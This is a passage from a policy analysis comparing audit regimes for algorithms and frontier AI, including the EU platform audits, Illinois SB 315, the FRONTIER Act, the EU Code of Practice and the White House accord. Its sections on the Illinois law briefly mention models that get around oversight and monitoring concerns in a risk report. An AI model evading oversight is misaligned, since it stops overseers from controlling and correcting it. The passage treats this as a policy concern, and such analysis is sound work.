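Defenders of these laws can reasonably argue that an audit system shouldn't be judged by its first year. Platforms had little time to prepare in 2024, and this kind of audit was new to both them and their auditors. EY, Deloitte and KPMG carried out 17 of the 19 audits, drawing mostly on their experience with financial and sustainability reports. KPMG's two surveys make it possible to compare the first round with the second.

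| | First round (2024) | Second round (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Services with a published audit | 19 | 23 |
| Overall opinion: positive | 0 | 1 |
| Overall opinion: positive with comments | 1 | 1 |
| Overall opinion: negative | 16 | 19 |
| No overall opinion | 2 | 2 |
| Obligations: positive | 72% | 79% |
| Obligations: positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
| Obligations: negative | 11% | 6% |

The overall opinions are almost useless for comparing platforms, because nearly all are negative. The opinions on individual obligations suggest real progress, but the percentages leave out obligations on which the auditor gave no opinion. Suppose a platform fails eight of its 80 obligations, or 10 per cent. If a new auditor withholds an opinion on four of those eight, the failure rate drops to about 5 per cent even though the platform has not changed. X's change of auditor would have had this kind of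 effect. Four services were also new in the second round. KPMG, as an auditor of these platforms, has an interest in showing that the system works.

Those distortions probably don't account for the whole change. Only X and AliExpress switched auditors, and some results got worse, which suggests that auditors weren't simply becoming more lenient. For example, platforms must tell people who report illegal content what they decided and how to challenge the decision, and the share failing this duty rose from 15 to 43 per cent. Failures on the rules for recommender systems, which had ranged from 13 to 25 per cent, fell to zero. Those rules mainly require platforms to explain their main settings and offer a feed that doesn't rely on profiling, and don't require the recommendations to be safe.

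Progress was weaker on the duties that matter most for safety. In the second round, auditors gave only 32 per cent of services an unqualified pass on identifying risks to society, and gave no opinion on another 18 per cent. KPMG found that more platforms had a formal process for assessing risks, but that documentation was still poor and interpretations still varied. EPD's *The Digital Services Act*, an analysis by two civil-society groups, compared platforms' own risk reports from both rounds and found "no meaningful evolution" in how they dealt with threats to elections and public debate. The two rounds haven't shown that better paperwork leads to better decisions, though it may come first.

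Only part of the third round was public on December 1, 2026, so it is too early to say whether the trend continued. Researchers can at least compare the published documents to check whether a platform followed the previous year's recommendations or quietly changed a benchmark. Scott and Jahangir's organisation has put the documents in a searchable library.

New York City keeps no public collection of audits, so Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours searching the websites of employers, vendors and auditors. They found audits for about 2 per cent of Fortune 500 companies, although an industry report says that over 98 per cent use software to track applicants. Some employers and auditors replace each old audit with the new one at the same web address. Wright and colleagues acknowledge that the law created work for auditors and a chance to try out methods, but say nobody can tell from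 the published audits whether it has reduced discrimination in hiring. A central archive would be a cheap improvement, though it would contain only audits from employers that acknowledged needing one.

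## Laws and pledges that now call for AI audits

New York's hiring law and the EU's platform rules cover particular uses of algorithms, while newer laws and pledges cover the companies that build the most capable models. Illinois will require annual audits of these companies from 2028, and a bill in Congress would require them nationwide. A voluntary EU code calls for outside testing. In December 2026, six American companies told the White House they would each hire an auditor by the end of the month.

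| | Illinois SB 315 | FRONTIER Act (a bill) | EU Code of Practice | White House pledges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whom it covers | Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million | Frontier developers that spend heavily on AI, in two tiers | Signatories whose models pose "systemic risk" | Six companies |
| What the outsider checks | Whether the company obeys the act and its own framework | The same kind of compliance; for the largest companies, also whether safeguards are adequate | What the model can do | Not stated |
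| Who may do it | A competent third party | A competent third party; for the largest companies, also a licensed verifier | A qualified independent evaluator | "An external auditor" |
| Access | Necessary materials | Materials, staff and systems | Enough for the tests | Not stated |
| Publication | A summary and a redacted report | A summary and a redacted report | A summary, where the risk calls for one | Not stated |
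| After a bad result | Advice, and possibly a fine for breaking the framework | Corrective plans, and a suspension order in an emergency | Possible fines under the EU AI Act | Not stated |

### Illinois

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's SB 315 on July 6, 2026. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the law closely follows California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, and its main addition is audits. Advocates had also wanted audits in those two laws, but neither legislature kept them, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*.

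The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires the auditor to check whether the company complies with the section on safety frameworks and disclosure. For the most part, the auditor compares the company's conduct with its own promises. The framework must address ten topics, including dangerous abilities, theft and internal use, but the act sets no minimum for any of them.

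Suppose one company promises not to release a model that helps novices with a weapon in at least one test out of ten, and another sets its limit at five out of ten. If both release models that help in three out of ten, the first company has broken its framework, while the second gets a clean audit. A company can also loosen its limit if it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days.

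The section's ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk requires more of auditors than its other parts, because they can't check compliance with it without forming their own view of the risk. How far they will go is hard to predict, since they could reasonably interpret the duty as a search for obvious lies.

The auditor must be competent and have experience of working with experts in frontier AI safety. Neither the auditor nor the company may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee cannot depend on the result. But the company still chooses the auditor, pays her and decides whether to hire her again, as Gujarat's factories did. The act doesn't define a financial interest, so it is unclear whether a firm could advise a company on its framework and then audit it. Illinois will charge large developers a share of the cost of running the act,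 and it could have collected audit fees the same way and paid the auditors itself.

The auditor gets access to "all materials reasonably necessary", including unredacted versions of what the company publishes, though the company can make her read them on its premises without taking notes. The act doesn't mention interviews or tests of the model. A cooperative company might offer both, but an uncooperative one could argue that "materials" means only documents. An auditor who only read documents would have less access than one working at the lowest of Brundage and colleagues' four assurance levels.

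The company must publish a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days of receiving the report. State officials also get the redacted copy. The act gives them no right to demand the full report, although the attorney general could probably obtain it in a lawsuit. This is a serious weakness. When METR reviewed Anthropic's risk report, the public version omitted the examples that most worried METR about monitoring.

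The company doesn't have to follow the auditor's recommendations, and a critical report carries no penalty in itself. But the attorney general can sue a company that violates its own framework, for up to $1 million for the first violation and up to $3 million for each later one, and the audit report may be the best evidence of the violation. A company that skips the audit faces the same penalties.

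Companies this large can easily afford an audit but may struggle to find auditors. MultiState notes that the 2028 start gives the field about a year and a half to build the necessary expertise. The act also requires audits to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", but frontier AI auditors have no equivalent of the standards accountants use.

### California and Virginia

California has started with two new measures on auditors, described in Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. SB 813 calls for a state agency to convene working groups on standards for independent verification organisations (IVOs), private bodies that a government recognises to verify AI developers or their systems. AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors and bans anyone not on it from offering or carrying out AI audits.

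According to the Coalition, neither measure requires developers to buy an audit, and SB 53 doesn't either. California will therefore have registered auditors before it requires any audits, while Illinois will require audits before it has registered auditors. Registration will also be weak evidence of an auditor's quality until the working groups produce standards for judging auditors. If the ban defines "audit" broadly, it could stop the outside researchers who have found some of the worst faults in AI products without anyone's permission.

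Johnson (2026) reports in *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* that lawmakers are still learning about the pitfalls of mandatory audits. Virginia's HB 797 gives legislators time to learn by directing a legislative commission to study the licensing of IVOs and recommend a law. The Coalition expects legislators to consider that law in early 2027. It is an advocacy group that advised on the Illinois bill and testified on the California ones, so its optimism about all three states is to be expected.

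### Regulatory markets

The theory behind IVOs comes largely from a 2019 proposal for "regulatory markets" by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, who was then at OpenAI and later co-founded Anthropic. Under their proposal, a government sets a result that companies must achieve, such as a maximum accident rate. It licenses private regulators, each with its own methods, and requires every company to hire one. The private regulators compete for clients, and the government withdraws the licence of any regulator whose clients miss the target.

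Hadfield and Clark argued that officials lack the knowledge and speed to write detailed rules for AI, while companies that regulate themselves have no duty to pursue public goals. A private regulator can pay for experts, and it profits from finding a cheaper way to reach the target.

This could work well for triage tools. Suppose the government allows a tool to miss at most 5 per cent of urgent patients. One private regulator requires long trials before release, and another relies on cheap monitoring afterwards. If both keep their clients' tools within that limit, vendors can sensibly choose the cheaper regulator. If tools overseen by the cheaper regulator miss 12 per cent, officials can find out by sampling hospital records.

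Catastrophes are too rare for officials to judge regulators by results. Suppose a good regulator keeps each developer's chance of causing one to 1 in 1,000 a year, and a lax regulator allows 1 in 100. If the lax regulator has five clients for five years, there is a 78 per cent chance that none of them causes a catastrophe. Officials therefore have to judge the regulators' methods, which takes the expertise they were assumed to lack. Meanwhile, developers have a reason to hire the lax regulator.

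An IVO has less power than the private regulators in the original proposal. It assesses a company and reports its findings, but leaves enforcement to the government.

### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) on July 23, 2026. It turns one part of their earlier draft, the Great American AI Act, into a separate bill, according to Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. OpenAI supports it. The bill was referred to two House committees on the day it was introduced, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows no later action. If it hasn't passed when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

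The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sets basic duties for all frontier developers and has two higher tiers for larger ones. A "large" developer has earned more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the past three years. A "very large" one has earned more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion. A start-up that spent $1 billion on development over three years while selling only $20 million a year would be large under this bill but would not be subject to the Illinois audits.

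Every large developer would need an annual compliance audit much like the Illinois one, with two improvements. The auditor could demand access to staff and systems as well as documents, and the Commerce Department would set minimum requirements for the frameworks.

Very large developers would also have to hire an IVO licensed by the department. The IVO would judge whether the company's safeguards are good enough, regardless of what the company had promised. The bill's test is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each.

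That test is hard to apply. Suppose a model will bring $50 billion of benefits but might cause a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. If an IVO multiplied cost by probability, the model would pass with a 4 per cent chance of catastrophe, because the expected harm would be $40 billion. Many people would find that risk intolerable, particularly if they got few of the benefits. And if nobody can estimate the chance more precisely than 1 to 10 per cent, the expected harm is between $10 billion and $100 billion, and the IVO can't tell whether the model passes.

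The procedure is better designed. The IVO reports at least every six months and sends each report to the department and the company at the same time, which leaves less room for the company to bargain over a draft. The company has 14 days to describe how it will correct any faults, and the IVO then has seven days to judge whether that is enough. If new information invalidates an earlier finding, the IVO must file a supplementary report within seven days. The department can also order an extra assessment, for example after a serious incident. The bill counts any loss of control of a frontier model as such an incident, even if nobody is hurt, so a breach like OpenAI's at Hugging Face might well qualify.

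A company that refused to hire an IVO or denied it access could pay up to $1 million a day. The bill contains no direct fine for having inadequate safeguards, though the department could write rules requiring some corrections. An IVO that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use, at first for up to 45 days. Violating a suspension order could cost $10 million a day, and a person who did so deliberately could go to prison.

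The department could also revoke an IVO's licence if a developer the IVO had verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless the IVO had reported the problem and the developer had ignored its advice. Losing the licence would put a firm that only does verification out of business. That is a much stronger deterrent to leniency than anything in the Illinois law, provided the department looks for bad assessments before a disaster happens.

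The department would have six months to write the rules, and the duty to hire an IVO would begin a year after the department licensed one with room for a client. If licensing took another six months, the duty would begin two years after the bill became law. If no applicant qualified, it would never begin. The sponsors seem aware of this risk, because the bill would have the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, report every year on how many IVOs exist and how independent they are.

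### Whether verification should limit liability

A company that pays for verification might want protection from lawsuits in return. In 2025, an early draft of California's SB 813 would have given developers of certified models a defence against claims for injury or property damage. The bill as the Transparency Coalition describes it covers only standards and procedures for independent verification organisations (IVOs).

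The argument for legal protection is that a voluntary scheme has to attract developers. Even a careful developer might not bother to get a certificate that gave it no protection against lawsuits. Legal protection costs the state nothing directly and gives companies a clear standard to meet.

But protecting certified developers from lawsuits can also remove a reason to be careful. Suppose a developer has a 1 per cent chance each year of causing $1 billion of harm, which courts would make it pay for. A safeguard that costs $3 million a year would halve that chance and save $5 million a year in expected damages, so the developer buys it. If a certificate blocked every claim, the safeguard would save the developer nothing, and the developer would buy it only if the verifier insisted. Even if victims could still win half of their cases, the safeguard would save only $2.5 million a year, less than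 it costs. Verifiers would then have to be at least as demanding as the courts, but a developer that can choose its verifier will look for a less demanding one.

The case for protecting audited companies from liability is even weaker when the law requires audits, because companies no longer need a reward for being audited. The Illinois act leaves existing legal duties and remedies intact. The FRONTIER Act gives developers no immunity either, although a favourable report would probably help them argue in court that they had taken care.

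It does protect licensed IVOs from lawsuits over catastrophes caused by models they had assessed. The only exception is for death or serious injury resulting from wilful misconduct, which the victim would have to prove by "clear and convincing evidence". Some protection seems necessary, since verifiers might otherwise refuse the work, but this immunity also covers carelessness. An IVO that never opened the files it was supposed to read might lose its licence but would owe the victims nothing unless they could show that it had acted wilfully.

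### The EU's Code of Practice

The EU AI Act puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk. It presumes this risk for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American thresholds. Developers can sign a Code of Practice to show how they meet these duties. Meta declined to sign it in 2025, so it has to show compliance some other way.

Signatories agree to have qualified outside evaluators test a model in addition to testing it themselves. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* treats this as evidence that regulators now value third-party assessment. A developer can skip the outside tests in two cases. The first is if the model is about as safe as one that has already been through the process, or safer. The second is if the developer looked early for a qualified evaluator, for instance through a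 public call open for 20 working days, and found none. In that case, it must allow for the added uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

The second exception could matter a lot while evaluators are scarce, particularly if developers set demanding terms. Its effect depends largely on who counts as qualified. The EU's AI Office held a workshop on that question and published the results in the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. The think tank interface wants the office to accredit evaluators itself.

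The Code calls for evaluations of models rather than audits of companies, so an evaluator could comply fully without learning whether a company's staff follow its safety policy. But the Commission can fine companies up to 3 per cent of worldwide revenue for breaching the AI Act's duties on these models. For a company with revenue of $100 billion, the maximum fine would be $3 billion, a thousand times the largest penalty for a single violation in Illinois.

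### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed an accord with the White House. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign. *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (Political Wire, 2026) calls the accord nonbinding. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that it set out four commitments without dates, and that the companies agreed on dates with the administration's AI task force in December.

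By December 31, each company is supposed to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By January 31, 2027, it should have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will "aim" to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The dated pledges also don't name the auditors or specify what they will examine, what standard they will use, what they will be allowed to see or whether anyone will publish the findings. A company could meet its pledge by signing a contract on December 31 with a firm that reads its policies for a week. Even a basic frontier audit takes a few weeks to a few months, so a board committee that meets in January probably won't have the auditor's conclusions.

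METR has already examined internal models at four of the six companies. It isn't clear whether continuing that work would count as hiring an auditor, but it would probably be more useful than hiring a firm that has never tested a frontier model.

Auditors have been among the accord's critics. In *Schellman CEO*, a commentary for Fortune, Avani Desai (2026), chief executive of Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance, objects to a "giant loophole" in the deal and asks who audits the auditors. Another auditor, writing in Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), argues that a credible market would stop careless firms from undercutting careful ones. Both would gain from rules that shut out cheaper competitors, but their concern is valid, because a company that can satisfy its pledge with any audit has little reason to pay for a good one.

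### Who should set the standards

Fathom, which promotes independent verification organisations (IVOs), welcomed the FRONTIER Act as a step towards a competitive market of verifiers. *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, published in the Washington Examiner, argues that the public relies almost entirely on what developers choose to reveal, and that independent labs are only beginning to change this. This is a good argument for independent verification, but it doesn't show that verifiers should compete for developers' business.

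Other groups want public bodies to control more of the process. The Transparency Coalition favours standards written into law, and sees the voluntary risk-management framework from NIST, the US standards agency, as a starting point. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes an independent body to accredit and fund evaluators. It says that safety claims rest entirely on tests by the companies themselves or by assessors they select. That overlooks the work of government institutes, but it is true of the Illinois audits. Tech Policy Press adds that many assessors are small and depend financially on the companies they evaluate. Independent funding would address that dependence directly, and private verifiers could still do the audits. For example, the government could license several firms, pay them from a levy and assign them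 to developers.

A third group worries mainly about conflicting state laws. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, the FRONTIER Act's sponsors want uniform national standards to avoid a patchwork of state laws. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, also see a patchwork emerging, while Davis Wright Tremaine sees the three states converging on a common model. For audits, the patchwork view seems more accurate, since only Illinois requires one. Illinois will also let developers comply by following equivalent federal rules, if any appear.

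The FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing their own duties on developers to disclose catastrophic risks, undergo audits or report incidents. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets of this ban. California's register might survive, because it regulates auditors rather than developers. The bill sets no later date for the ban to take effect, but it gives developers a year before their first federal audit. If Congress passed it in late 2027, the Illinois audits due to begin in January 2028 could be blocked, and no federal audits would be due until late that year.

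The sponsors' earlier draft was much broader. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) reports that the House Democratic Commission on AI rejected that draft within hours, even though several Democrats supported it.

### How the Illinois law measures up

The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a civil-liberties group, favours outside assessment but thinks legislators can easily get it wrong. It has set out eight factors that effective assessment requires. CDT's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system could miss the most important sources of risk, neglect the harms that affect people most, or protect AI companies more than the public. It cites New York City's hiring law as an example of rules too narrow to change much.

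The Illinois law covers sources of risk fairly well. It requires a company's framework to address models used only internally, theft of model weights, and models that get around oversight. An auditor who looked only at public products would miss all three. But the auditor checks whether the company followed its own plan for these risks, so if the plan is poor, even a thorough audit could leave the largest risk unaddressed.

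The Illinois law does worse on everyday harms. Like SB 53, it covers only the risk of a catastrophe in a single incident, which leaves out biased hiring tools and chatbots that encourage users to harm themselves. Its audits will therefore help few of the people whom AI harms in an ordinary year. Legislators kept the scope narrow because auditors can't examine everything and catastrophic risks have few other safeguards. The Center for Democracy and Technology's companion piece, *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), also notes that there is little agreement about which AI risks matter most.

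Whether the Illinois law protects companies more than the public will depend on how companies use the audit reports. The law doesn't protect them from lawsuits, and it requires auditors to describe material departures from the framework, their methods and any conflicts of interest. But auditors don't have to list what the company refused to show them, which the federal bill would require of an IVO. A company could therefore advertise that it had "substantially complied" after an audit in which the auditor saw only documents. Illinois could easily fix this before 2028 by requiring auditors to list refused requests and by giving state officials the full report.
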